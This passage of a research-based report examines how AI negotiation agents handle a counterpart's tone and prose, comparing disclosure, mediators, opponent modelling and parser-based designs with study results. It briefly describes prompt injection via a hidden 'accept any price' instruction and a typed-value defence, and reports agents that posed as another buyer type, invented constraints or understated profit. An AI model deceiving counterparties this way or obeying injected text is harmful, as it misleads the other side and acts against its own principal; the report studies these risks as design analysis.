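- the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, with no outside subsidy (*budget balance*);
- every trade that would benefit both sides takes place (*efficiency*).

So no choice of preference fields can guarantee both honest reports and every worthwhile trade in such a case, with or without a mediator. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

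The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a deal is possible. In the grocery experiment, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was never above $2.10 and the buyer's was never below it, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that most good trades fail or that disclosure is useless.

The clinic's case also differs from the theorem's because it involves several issues and perhaps years of repeat orders. A supplier that exaggerates its costs may lose the next contract. Most importantly, the theorem is about incentives to misreport and would hold even if both agents ignored tone, so it gives no reason to prefer guesses based on tone to a stated ranking.

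### Disclosing a ranking instead of exact values

A principal can disclose enough to reveal a good trade while withholding the figures that help the other side take most of the gain. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by having two agents trade goods. Each agent held most of one good and preferred the other, and their holdings were public. In one condition an agent also saw how its counterpart ranked the goods, and in another it saw its counterpart's exact values. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in the same 90 markets, exchanging up to eight messages in each. The table shows the total gain as a share of the maximum for four of the ten models.

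| Model | Ranking disclosed | Exact values disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The models that already did very well with the ranking did worse with exact values. One reason may be that GPT-6 Sol made more counter-offers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to do this, the average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The other two models in the table needed the extra detail to find better trades.

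Exact values also helped more when there was more to trade. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum. The clinic has only three issues, and its ranking is enough to show that it should pay for speed, but a contract with dozens of terms might need weights.

The experimenters supplied this information, and it was always true. In a real negotiation, a clinic could publish a false ranking as easily as false weights.

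### Giving the values to a mediator

The two sides could instead give their exact weights to a mediator, which would propose a package without showing either side the other's weights. In the clinic's case, a mediator maximizing the combined score would propose a price of $220 and delivery in two weeks. It could set the warranty anywhere in the range, because a longer warranty raises the clinic's score by exactly as much as it lowers the manufacturer's.

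Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 of their markets with four models. A third copy of the model acted as a mediator and proposed one trade to maximise the total gain, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. When the mediator knew the agents' exact values, it came close to the maximum. When it had only a ranking of those values, or no information about them, it did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't learn anything by talking to the agents. The mediator had a different goal and prompt from the negotiators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who received the information.

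A mediator can collect information gradually instead of all at the start. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes one that asks the agents repeated questions while it searches for a package that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The clinic might only have to say whether it prefers three weeks at $215 or four at $205, and would never have to reveal a full set of weights.

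Both companies still have to trust whoever runs the mediator. A clinic is unlikely to give its reservation value to a platform that the manufacturer owns. A protocol in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) replaces the trusted party with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method by which several computers calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. The protocol worked with more agents than in earlier tests, but it needed extra computation and communication. Neither cryptography nor a trusted mediator can stop a company from entering false weights.

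### Reading priorities from the pattern of offers

Even if the clinic discloses nothing, the manufacturer can infer the clinic's priorities from its offers, without relying on tone. Suppose the clinic's agent has made these four offers, ending with the terms of C-1.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | 2 weeks | 3 years |
| 2 | $187 | 2 weeks | 3 years |
| 3 | $194 | 2 weeks | 2 years |
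| 4 | $200 | 2 weeks | 2 years |

A *frequency model* counts how often each term appears in the other side's offers. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) explains that the most frequent terms suggest which options the other side likes best, and changes between successive groups of offers suggest how much each issue matters to them. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competition agent that updates such a model with every bid it receives.

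In a simplified count of changes across the clinic's offers, delivery never changed, the warranty changed once and the price changed three times. Ranking the issues by how rarely they changed correctly puts delivery first, but wrongly puts the warranty above the price, which changes in nearly every offer because it moves in small steps. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) notes this weakness of frequency methods, which suit issues with a few distinct options and otherwise need a distance measure designed for the domain.

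A *Bayesian model* starts with several possible sets of weights and asks which would best explain the offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* uses the rule

P(offer | weights) ∝ exp(−(U(offer) − u*)² / 2σ²),

where u* is the score that the other side is assumed to be aiming for at that stage and σ allows for deviations from it. The clinic's fourth offer scores 0.75 if its true weights are 0.3 for price and 0.5 for delivery, and 0.65 if those two are the other way round. Suppose the manufacturer thinks both are equally likely and sets σ at 0.1. If it assumes that the clinic is aiming for 0.8, the probability that delivery comes first rises to 73 percent. If it assumes 0.7, the offer changes nothing. If it assumes 0.6, the probability falls to 27 percent. The same offer can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how ambitious the manufacturer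 thinks the clinic is being.

*Preference Estimation* tested the method in a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, using GPT-4.1, now an older model. The average squared error in one party's estimates of the others' scores was 189 with offers alone and 159 when a parser also extracted evidence from the prose. When all six parties used the method, they reached full agreement in 56 percent of trials with offers alone and 62 percent with offers and prose. This suggests that ignoring prose loses some useful information, at least when the parties speak truthfully.

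Offers can also mislead. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, one type of buyer had a reason to pose as the other and did so at an average rate of 13.8 percent per negotiation, compared with a rate of 1.3 percent for the other type.

Offers can also reveal what a principal wants to hide. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists clues an observer could use to estimate an unstated limit, including how quickly an agent replies, how large its concessions are and how its offers level off. If the clinic raises its offer by $7, $7, $6 and then $1, the manufacturer may reasonably suspect that the clinic is near its maximum. Keeping the reservation value out of the fields therefore protects it only partly.

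### Agents that knew the priorities and used them badly

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether agents benefit from knowing the other side's preferences, using a car sale with ten terms, such as price, delivery, model and warranty. Each side scored deals by a private, randomly weighted sum of the terms. In some conditions, an agent's prompt contained a truthful summary of the other side's preferences, which sorted the terms into "critical", "important" and "flexible" and gave the preferred direction for each. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B for both sides and ran 100 negotiations per condition. In the scores below, 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

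| Who had the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained (0.070) and the seller again lost (0.016).

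The combined scores appear to cover only completed deals, and among those, disclosure seems to help modestly. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, the combined score is about 0.95 with no information, 0.87 when only the seller is informed, and 0.99 when both sides are.

The agents used the information in their reasoning. A separate model read that reasoning and checked whether the preferences they attributed to the other side were among that side's five strongest and ran in the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right about 70 percent of the time. Because the summary was in their prompts, this doesn't show that they were good at working out preferences for themselves.

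They then asked for too little in return. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but they rarely gained on their own priorities in exchange. When a seller gave way on the model or the interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer had given way. The final price also followed the first price either side proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. In the clinic's negotiation, this would be like a manufacturer learning that the clinic is in a hurry and promising delivery in two weeks without charging extra.

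The prompts may have encouraged some of this, because they included the statements that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. But informed agents also had instructions to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most, and they mostly didn't.

The researchers then required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient. In one example, two proposals that each made sense alone cancelled out. The buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in price, and the seller replied by adding accessories in return for a worse one.

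Both models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones can be much better at using the information they have. In Erdogan and colleagues' exchange of goods, giving GPT-6 Sol exact values instead of a ranking raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points in the markets that favoured that agent, and lowered the first agent's gain by 22.5 points. A clinic that publishes its weights might therefore face a manufacturer's agent that fails to use the information, or one that uses it to take more of the gain for itself.

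## Separating the part that decides from the part that handles prose

Companies that exchange typed offers may still want their agents to talk. The manufacturer might mention that it has monitors in a warehouse near the clinic, a fact its offer format may have no field for. Deleting message text would lose such facts, while an instruction to ignore tone works only if the model follows it. A designer can instead keep the conversation and split the agent so that the component choosing the next offer never receives the other side's wording.

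### Parser, manager and generator

This separation predates negotiating agents built on large language models. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes agents with three parts. A *parser* turns each utterance into a dialogue act, a short formal label such as propose(price=50). A *manager* chooses the next act based on those so far. A *generator* then puts that act into words.

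He and colleagues weren't trying to discount tone. The neural networks of the time, which went straight from words to words, were hard to control, and training them to get better prices often left them repeating a few phrases. But their solution also limits what tone can do. The manager chooses the next act *z* from the distribution

P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, c),

where *c* is the scenario, such as the item for sale and the agent's target price. The utterances don't appear in this expression, so tone can affect the decision only by changing what the parser produces.

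Their parser looks for prices and keywords, checks them against an ordered list of rules and takes the first match. These are some of the rules for haggling over a price.

| Act | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| propose | The first price anyone mentions |
| counter | A new price |
| vague-price | No price, but a phrase such as "too high" or "come down" |
| agree | A word such as "ok", "great" or "deal", and no negative word |
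| inquire | A question word at the start, or a word such as "do" or "are" |
| unknown | No rule matches |

### One clinic message through all three parts

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses this design, with delivery time added to the acts, and has offered monitors at $190 each with delivery in five weeks. The clinic's agent replies either "Thank you so much! We could perhaps manage $200 a monitor for delivery in two weeks" or "$200 a monitor, two weeks. That is what we need."

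| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Either message | counter(price=200, delivery_days=14) |
| Manager | The acts so far and the manufacturer's own targets | counter(price=205, delivery_days=14) |
| Generator | The new act and the whole conversation | "We can deliver in two weeks at $205 a monitor." |

Both messages contain a new price, so both become the same act, and the manager has no basis for treating the courteous clinic as more patient. The manager could still underestimate how much the clinic cares about delivery, because the act contains only what the clinic asked for.

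The generator receives the clinic's wording, so it can respond politely to a thank-you. In the 2018 version, it searched a store of human dialogues for a sentence used for the same act in a similar context, then filled in a template such as "How about [price]?" The clinic's tone could affect the wording of the reply but not its terms.

The barrier also blocks useful content. In one of the human dialogues that He and colleagues collected, the seller of a used television asks for $245 and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The parser records this as counter(245). The buyer replies with $225 including delivery, which becomes counter(225). These acts give the manager the $20 gap between the two sides, but omit that delivery is part of the bargain. He and colleagues accepted this loss because they meant the acts to capture only the rough shape of a dialogue.

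### What the division achieved in 2018

He et al. trained their agents on 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over Craigslist listings, then had people bargain with the agents online. They measured each agent's utility on a scale where 1 means the agent got its target price and 0 means the price was halfway between the two sides' targets. People also rated how human each agent's behaviour seemed, from 1 to 5.

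| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, imitating people | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Dialogue acts, imitating people | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Dialogue acts, with prices set by rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Words only, trained for its own gain | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Dialogue acts, trained for its own gain | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

The agent that worked only with words gave in too easily. In one conversation it offered $52 for a fitness tracker, the seller answered "So I will deliver it for 60. Deal?", and the agent agreed at once. He et al. attribute this to phrases like "deal" and "I can do that", which are so common in negotiations that the model produced them readily. The agent whose prices came from rules reached just as many deals, on much better terms.

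Separating the parts did not guarantee a sensible strategy. When He and colleagues rewarded the act-based agent for its own gain, it learned to insist on one price, which annoyed people and led them to leave. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the experiment didn't vary the other side's tone, so it shows that the design can work but not how many mistaken inferences it prevents.

### What language-model agents kept

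Large language models made the separate parts look unnecessary. In *AgreeMate*, a student project, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) removed the parser and had a single Llama model choose an act and write the matching sentence, to test whether the model could do the parser's work itself. The model still labels each message with an act, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to follow. But it chooses the label after reading the whole conversation, so the counterpart's tone can still affect the decision.

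Combining the jobs can also leak an agent's instructions and strategy into its messages to the other side. This happened repeatedly when Chatterjee and colleagues tried to train a model with one billion parameters, so they used a larger model instead.

Xia and colleagues took the opposite approach the same year in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*. A separate program, the offer generator, computes the buyer's price, and the language model acts as a narrator that puts the offer into words. A seller's flattery can change the model's wording, but not the price the program calculates.

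*FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in an agent for sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. One language model extracts the buyer's price from the chat, including relative prices such as "20% off". A planner, also a language model, chooses one of seven acts, such as countering, rejecting or answering a question. If the act needs a price, ordinary software draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. Another language-model step then writes the message.

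The planner reads the buyer's actual words, so a desperate or charming buyer could still influence whether the agent counters or holds firm. But if the agent counters, the sampler sets the amount.

Kong and colleagues tested the parts separately. The last column below shows where the final price fell, on average, between the seller's minimum (0 percent) and the listed price (100 percent). By their formula, a higher figure is better for the seller, although they describe it as better for the buyer.

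| Version | Deals reached | Final price within the seller's range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price extractor only | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With dialogue acts only | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With all parts | 69.3% | 15.4% |

Most of the improvement came from turning the buyer's price into a number. Choosing an act before writing improved prices but hardly changed the number of deals. Another model, GPT-4o, judged when a deal had occurred, so the figures also include its mistakes.

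On each turn, the software picks one of seven "language skills" at random, including humour, an emotional appeal and a warning that the item may soon sell out. Because the choice is random, the agent's tone gives a buyer's agent no information about the seller, and the warning is not a sign of how the seller feels about the sale.

### Fixing the offer before adding the tone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, applied the separation strictly in TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language-model agent haggles over one price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden reservation value, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas decide whether it accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer. Apart from limits that keep the price within bounds, a counter-offer follows

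next price = last price − λ × (last price − r) + noise,

where *r* is the reservation value and λ is the share of the remaining distance that the counterpart gives up. A seller that last asked for $220, would accept $180 and has a λ of 0.26 would come down to about $209.60 before noise.

The simulator chooses a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or applying pressure) only after the action and price are fixed. It passes these to a voice model, GPT-5.2, which writes a short message around the action and price. The same price of $209.60 can therefore come with a friendly or a tense message.

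A real clinic could build its agent this way. The voice model receives its role, the action, the price, the chosen tone and a summary of the public history, but not the reservation value, so it can't disclose the clinic's limit as the agents in Liu's disclosure test did. A fixed neutral tone would also stop the wording from reflecting the clinic's stance. The offers themselves could still reveal something about the limit and the stance.

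Zhang and colleagues also used the simulator to measure how a counterpart's tone affects the agent on the other side. They made two pairs of counterparts. The two in each pair follow the same bargaining rules, but one's tone reflects its stance, while the other always sounds neutral and firm. With the default settings, a conciliatory counterpart whose tone reflects its stance sounds positive about 75 percent of the time, and an aggressive one about 2 percent. Tone is therefore good evidence of stance in these negotiations, unlike the random language skills in *FishBargain*.

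All 13 models still earned less when the tone was informative. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the interval excluded zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle.

A warm counterpart in this simulator is more likely to concede quickly, so an agent that used this evidence well would have held out for more. The simulator chooses stance separately from reservation value, so warmth is unrelated to the counterpart's limit. The models did worse with this accurate information than without it. A parser that removed tone before the decision would probably have increased their earnings, even though it would have discarded real evidence.

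This comes closer than the competition results to showing how tone alone changes bargaining behaviour. The control isn't perfect, because the counterpart reacts to what the agent does, and the two conditions can therefore produce different offers under the same rules. The effect also depends on what else the agent can see. When Zhang and colleagues gave 11 of the models real Amazon products with a public reference price, the loss shrank for every model, by a median of 4.0 points. The range of possible prices was also much wider in that version, so the reference price may not be the whole reason.

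### Turning the other side's words into evidence

A manufacturer may not want to discard what the clinic says about its priorities. The estimator in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* lets some of it through. As described earlier, its language model reduces statements to a target and a stance, so "Delivery matters to us" becomes (delivery, prefer). A formula then gives the probability of that signal for each possible set of weights:

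P(prefer issue x | weights) = wₓ / (w₁ + … + w_M).

A buyer that puts half its weight on delivery is therefore more likely to mention delivery than one that puts 30 percent on it. The estimator combines this with the evidence from offers:

P(weights | offer, words) ∝ P(offer | weights) × P(words | weights) × P(weights).

In the earlier example, the clinic's weights were either 0.5 for delivery and 0.3 for price, or the reverse. Its latest offer could raise the probability that delivery had the higher weight to 73 percent. The signal (delivery, prefer) then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, which raises the probability to 82 percent.

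The six parties reached full agreement in 62 percent of trials with this method, but in only 37 percent when they negotiated from a prompt with no separate estimate. The rate was 32 percent when every agent had a language model guess the others' scores directly, although one party's guesses were almost as accurate on average as the combined estimator's (an average squared error of 163, compared with 159). The researchers suggest that the combined method did better because its accuracy was more even across the parties.

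The words did not always help. They reduced the error in estimating the environmental group's scores from 324 to 201, but increased the error for the mayor's scores from 112 to 159. The parties also reached deals that satisfied at least five of the six, including both with a veto, slightly more often with offers alone (92 percent) than with words added (89 percent).

The method's assumption that statements are broadly truthful is risky with a supplier or a customer. If the clinic falsely said that price mattered most, the same calculation would lower the probability that delivery mattered most from 73 to 62 percent. A second false statement would lower it to about 49 percent, cancelling everything the manufacturer had learned from the offer. The reliability setting the researchers propose would reduce this effect.

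### How tone gets past the parser

A parser's output can also depend on tone. Suppose the manufacturer has just made an offer and the clinic replies, "Two weeks would be great." The clinic is asking for a different date, but under the 2018 rules the parser classifies the reply as an agreement because it contains the word "great". This could end the bargaining on the wrong terms. If the clinic instead writes "We need two weeks", the reply matches none of the rules in the table and the parser labels it "unknown".

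A modern language model is unlikely to make that mistake, but it still has to interpret vaguer wording. "Two weeks would be nice" could be a mild wish or a polite statement of an urgent need. The estimator's signals don't vary in strength, so its parser must either record (delivery, prefer) at full weight or leave it out. If it records the signal for "need" and omits it for "would be nice", the manufacturer's estimate is 82 percent with the first wording and 73 percent with the second, even though the clinic's offers are the same.

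Adding a strength field might make this worse. The parser would label "need" as strong and "would be nice" as weak, and the estimator would treat those labels as facts about the clinic. Nothing in the data would show that the difference came from a procurement platform's house style.

The parser's prompt in *Preference Estimation* creates two further problems. It requires at least one signal from every agent and allows signals the agent never stated, so the parser may have to find a preference in a message that contains only thanks. The parser must also consider the deals each agent has proposed. If it infers (delivery, prefer) from the clinic's offer, the estimator counts that offer twice, and the probability rises from 73 to 82 percent without any new evidence.

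Repetition can have a similar effect. If the estimator treats each mention of delivery as a separate signal, one mention raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 62.5 percent, and three raise it to 82 percent. An agent that often restates its position would then make its principal seem more determined.

*Preference Estimation* doesn't report how often its parser was wrong. Some evidence on extraction comes from Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, a system that coaches people in bargaining. GPT-4 extracts the price from a buyer's turn, and a formula then checks whether the buyer conceded too much. A counter-offer counts as strong if

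new offer < (buyer's last offer + min(seller's offer, buyer's limit)) / 2.

Shea and colleagues compared the system's judgements with human labels on 494 turns from business students' spoken negotiations. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. The system scored 0.85 for judging the strength of opening offers and 0.73 for counter-offers. It scored 0.67 for deciding whether an offer came with a reason, which depends on language rather than a formula.

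These scores cover the whole process, so they don't measure the error rate for prices alone. A slightly wrong price may not change the judgement, and the judgement can be wrong even when the price is correct if the system has misidentified which turn contains an offer. The task is hard because speakers in the transcripts don't always commit to a single price. One buyer says, "Probably around $11,000 or $12,000." Newer models should do better than GPT-4, but they still can't extract a single price when the speaker hasn't chosen one.

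A restyling test of the parser alone would count how often its acts or signals differ between courteous and curt versions of the same messages. This would take less work than comparing whole negotiations, because the parser's outputs are short and software can compare them exactly.

### A reader that returns only typed values

A stricter design guards against misleading or hostile text from the other side. One language model reads the text but can't make offers, call tools or see the principal's limits. It may return only values of types the designer chose in advance, such as a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. Ordinary software rejects anything else. The component that decides receives these values and the typed offers, but never the text.

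For the clinic's longer message, which thanked the manufacturer, ranked delivery above the warranty and mentioned another supplier, the reader might return this:

```json
{
  "claimed_priority": "delivery",
  "claims_rival_offer": true,
  "asks_question": false,
  "other_content": false
}
```

If the priority can be price, delivery, warranty or none, the four fields allow 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, or five bits of information. However skilfully the clinic's agent writes, its message can reach the deciding component only as one of these combinations. The field names also show a developer each way the message could influence the decision, and the developer can decide how much a claimed priority should count.

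The design also limits prompt injection. A hidden instruction in the message, such as "accept any price", might cause the reader to return false values, but it can't reach the deciding component as an instruction because no field can contain one. An acceptance should still come only through a typed acceptance message. If the reader could fill in an "accepted" field, one misleading sentence could result in an $8,000 order.

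The limit restricts how much information gets through but doesn't ensure that it is correct. A warm tone could still make the reader return "none" where a curt one would make it return "delivery". Designers can also undo the protection by adding a free-text summary. If the reader writes "They seem relaxed about timing", it passes on its impression of the clinic's tone, which the deciding component can't check against the original.

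The reader also discards facts that the designer didn't anticipate. The output above records that a rival offer exists but omits its delivery time of three weeks, which would help the manufacturer decide how much to charge for speed. Adding a field for the rival's delivery time would fix that case, but the reader would still discard other unanticipated facts, such as a discount for taking monitors in damaged boxes. It would also drop some remarks about the principal, including the accurate hint in Li and Shi's example that a car's owner was "pretty motivated".

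The harm from losing such remarks depends on how the deciding component would have used them. The agents in TERMS-Bench earned less when they had access to an informative tone, while the parties in *Preference Estimation* agreed more often when they could use one another's statements. A manufacturer might therefore let through explicit claims about priorities and block impressions of mood.

The "other_content" field can recover some of what remains. If the clinic writes that its loading bay closes at noon, the reader returns "true" for this field because the remark fits no other field. The manufacturer's agent can then ask the clinic to put the restriction in the offer's terms, or hold the order until an employee has read the message.

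## What happens when agents exchange offers without conversation

If two companies drop the message text and exchange only typed offers, their agents can't misread each other's tone, but they also can't explain their offers. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what an explanation adds with two proposals to split a partnership 40–60. In one, the proposer credits the other side's expertise with most of the future success. In the other, the proposer points to the resources it has already invested. These two reasons could easily get different replies, even though the split is the same.

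The clinic would have a similar problem if the manufacturer changed its delivery time from two weeks to three. The clinic couldn't tell from the number alone whether the manufacturer was waiting for a shipment of panels or bargaining. If the clinic knew about the panels, it could ask for 20 monitors now and 20 later.

### A supply contract with and without messages

Liang and Xu measured the cost of removing messages in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Customer demand *D* averages either 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the buyer knows which average applies, and the seller starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Their expected profits are

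buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller's profit = T − 30q,

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell.

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, so the joint gain depends only on the quantity. It is greatest when the buyer orders the average demand. With high demand, an order of 80 units creates a joint gain of about $2,160, and a payment of $3,200 gives the buyer about $1,360 of it, a *buyer share* of 63 percent. A deal's *efficiency* is its joint gain as a percentage of the maximum, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. If the two sides instead settled on 60 units, the joint gain would be about $1,795, an efficiency of 83 percent. Each round of delay also reduced the value of a deal to the agents, but the efficiency figures below leave out this discount.

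Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargain with a copy of itself for up to ten rounds. They ran 2,160 of these negotiations with messages, then another 2,160 in which the agents could send only numbers and decisions to accept or reject.

In the first set, offers already had separate fields for quantity and payment, alongside a message. The experiment therefore shows what message text contributes once offers are structured, but not what happens when companies replace prose offers with structured ones.

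### More failed deals, mostly with weaker models

In the table, the first figure in each pair is with messages and the second is with numbers only.

| Models | Agreement | Efficiency | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 98.9% → 96.4% | 95.4% → 92.8% | 2.98 → 3.15 |
| Flagship (such as GPT-5.2) | 100% → 100% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 3.25 → 3.23 |
| Mid-tier (such as GPT-5-mini) | 99.9% → 98.8% | 96.4% → 92.5% | 2.93 → 3.39 |
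| Baseline (such as GPT-4o-mini) | 96.8% → 90.6% | 91.0% → 87.7% | 2.75 → 2.81 |

The number of failed negotiations rose from 24 with messages to about 78 without them. Those extra failures explain nearly all of the loss in efficiency. Completed deals averaged 96.5 percent efficiency with messages and 96.3 percent without them, calculated by dividing efficiency by the agreement rate.

The mid-tier models were different, because their completed deals also got worse, with efficiency falling from 96.5 to 93.6 percent by the same calculation. Much of that drop came from Qwen3-32B, whose efficiency fell from 96.1 to 85.7 percent. The flagship models completed every negotiation with or without conversation and lost only 0.6 points of efficiency.

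The messages contained both useful information and much posturing. A separate model classified 13,023 turns from the negotiations with messages. In 56.5 percent of these turns, an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. Agents understated their profit in 14.1 percent of turns and invented a constraint in 9.4 percent. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory, and a self-interested agent can still make a valid point about fairness.

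Buyers also revealed whether their demand was high or low, directly or by implication, in about half of their messages, and posed as the opposite type in 4 percent or fewer. The seller could often have learned this from the offers. When buyers moved first, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6.

### Who gained when the messages disappeared

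The average buyer share barely changed, rising from 53.5 to 54.8 percent, but some individual models moved a long way.

| Model | Buyer share with messages | Buyer share with numbers only | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | No |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | Yes |
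| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | No |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | No |

The five models without a detectable change may still have been affected. Qwen3-32B's buyer share fell by 6.6 points, more than either Gemini model's did, but its results varied too much to rule out chance. GPT-4o-mini's jump is hard to interpret because one side lost money in 36.2 percent of its deals with messages, and a share of the gain means little in those deals.

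With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer gained 9.4 points and the seller lost the same amount when messages were removed. Liang and Xu attribute this to the model's sellers bargaining better with language. The experiment removed the sellers' arguments, false claims and tone together, so any of these could be the reason. A seller using this model would therefore have a reason to refuse a numbers-only protocol that the buyer would welcome.

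Liang and Xu conclude that the differences between providers persisted without messages, and that the order of the three providers stayed the same. Their figures support the claim about order for the flagship models, where the buyer share remained lowest for OpenAI and highest for Alibaba. But the order changes when each provider's three models are averaged. OpenAI's buyer share rises from 40 to 52 percent and Google's falls from 50 to 46, so Google's becomes the lowest. Alibaba's stays highest, at 67 percent.

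Large differences between models can remain without conversation because each model still decides how much to ask for and what to accept, and it can do so in its usual way. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different providers and let them exchange messages, Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82 to 92 percent of the gain in its first offer, while Qwen3-Max kept an average of only 27.3 percent as the seller. Weak selling is therefore probably a large part of why the buyer got 91 percent when Qwen3-Max bargained against itself. The study doesn't show what in each model's training caused these habits.

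### Haggling over a house in numbers

People also reach fewer agreements when they can exchange only numbers. In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people negotiate the price of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. When the pairs could talk over an audio call, 97.2 percent agreed on a price, compared with 90.0 percent when they could only type numbers. Pairs also made fewer new offers when they could talk, about 6 instead of 18, and finished in 6.5 minutes instead of 9.5.

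The average price was just under $230,000 in both groups, but the standard deviation was $10,400 with typed numbers and $3,100 with speech. Prices that stay between $225,000 and $235,000 can't have a standard deviation much above $5,000, so some of the people typing numbers must have agreed to a price outside that range, which was bad for one side. The experiment compared speech with typing as well as words with numbers, so the lack of explanations may not be the only cause of the wider spread.

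Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, gave the same house to four small OpenAI models, all now old. They ran 100 negotiations per model, with each model bargaining against itself, and compared free text with numeric offers alone. To describe how each side's offers moved, they fitted the curve

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

The tanh function makes an S-shape, so offers can start almost flat, move quickly and then level off. The anchor *d* is the price at the centre of the movement, *b* is half the total distance, *a* sets the speed and *c* sets the timing. For a negotiation of *T* turns, they then calculated

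rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T).

A value near 1 means the agent made most of its concessions in a short burst, and a value near 0 means it spread them out.

| Model | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's rigidity, free text | Buyer's rigidity, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
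| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Removing the text changed no model's median price by more than $500. Each model also conceded in much the same pattern with or without text, so its offers depended more on which model it was than on whether it could write messages.

In both conditions, the buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the other side. But the buyer prompts they published for a later experiment give $225,000 as the target price. If the prompts in this experiment did too, the buyers were following instructions.

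The study's comparison with people is less useful. It uses data from Heddaya and colleagues but gives an average of about 5 turns for people exchanging numbers, while the original paper reports 29.

### Shorter messages between cooperating agents

Prose also takes time to generate. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents shared a goal and had no reason to mislead each other, so the results are more relevant to the generation time and clarity of messages than to bargaining.

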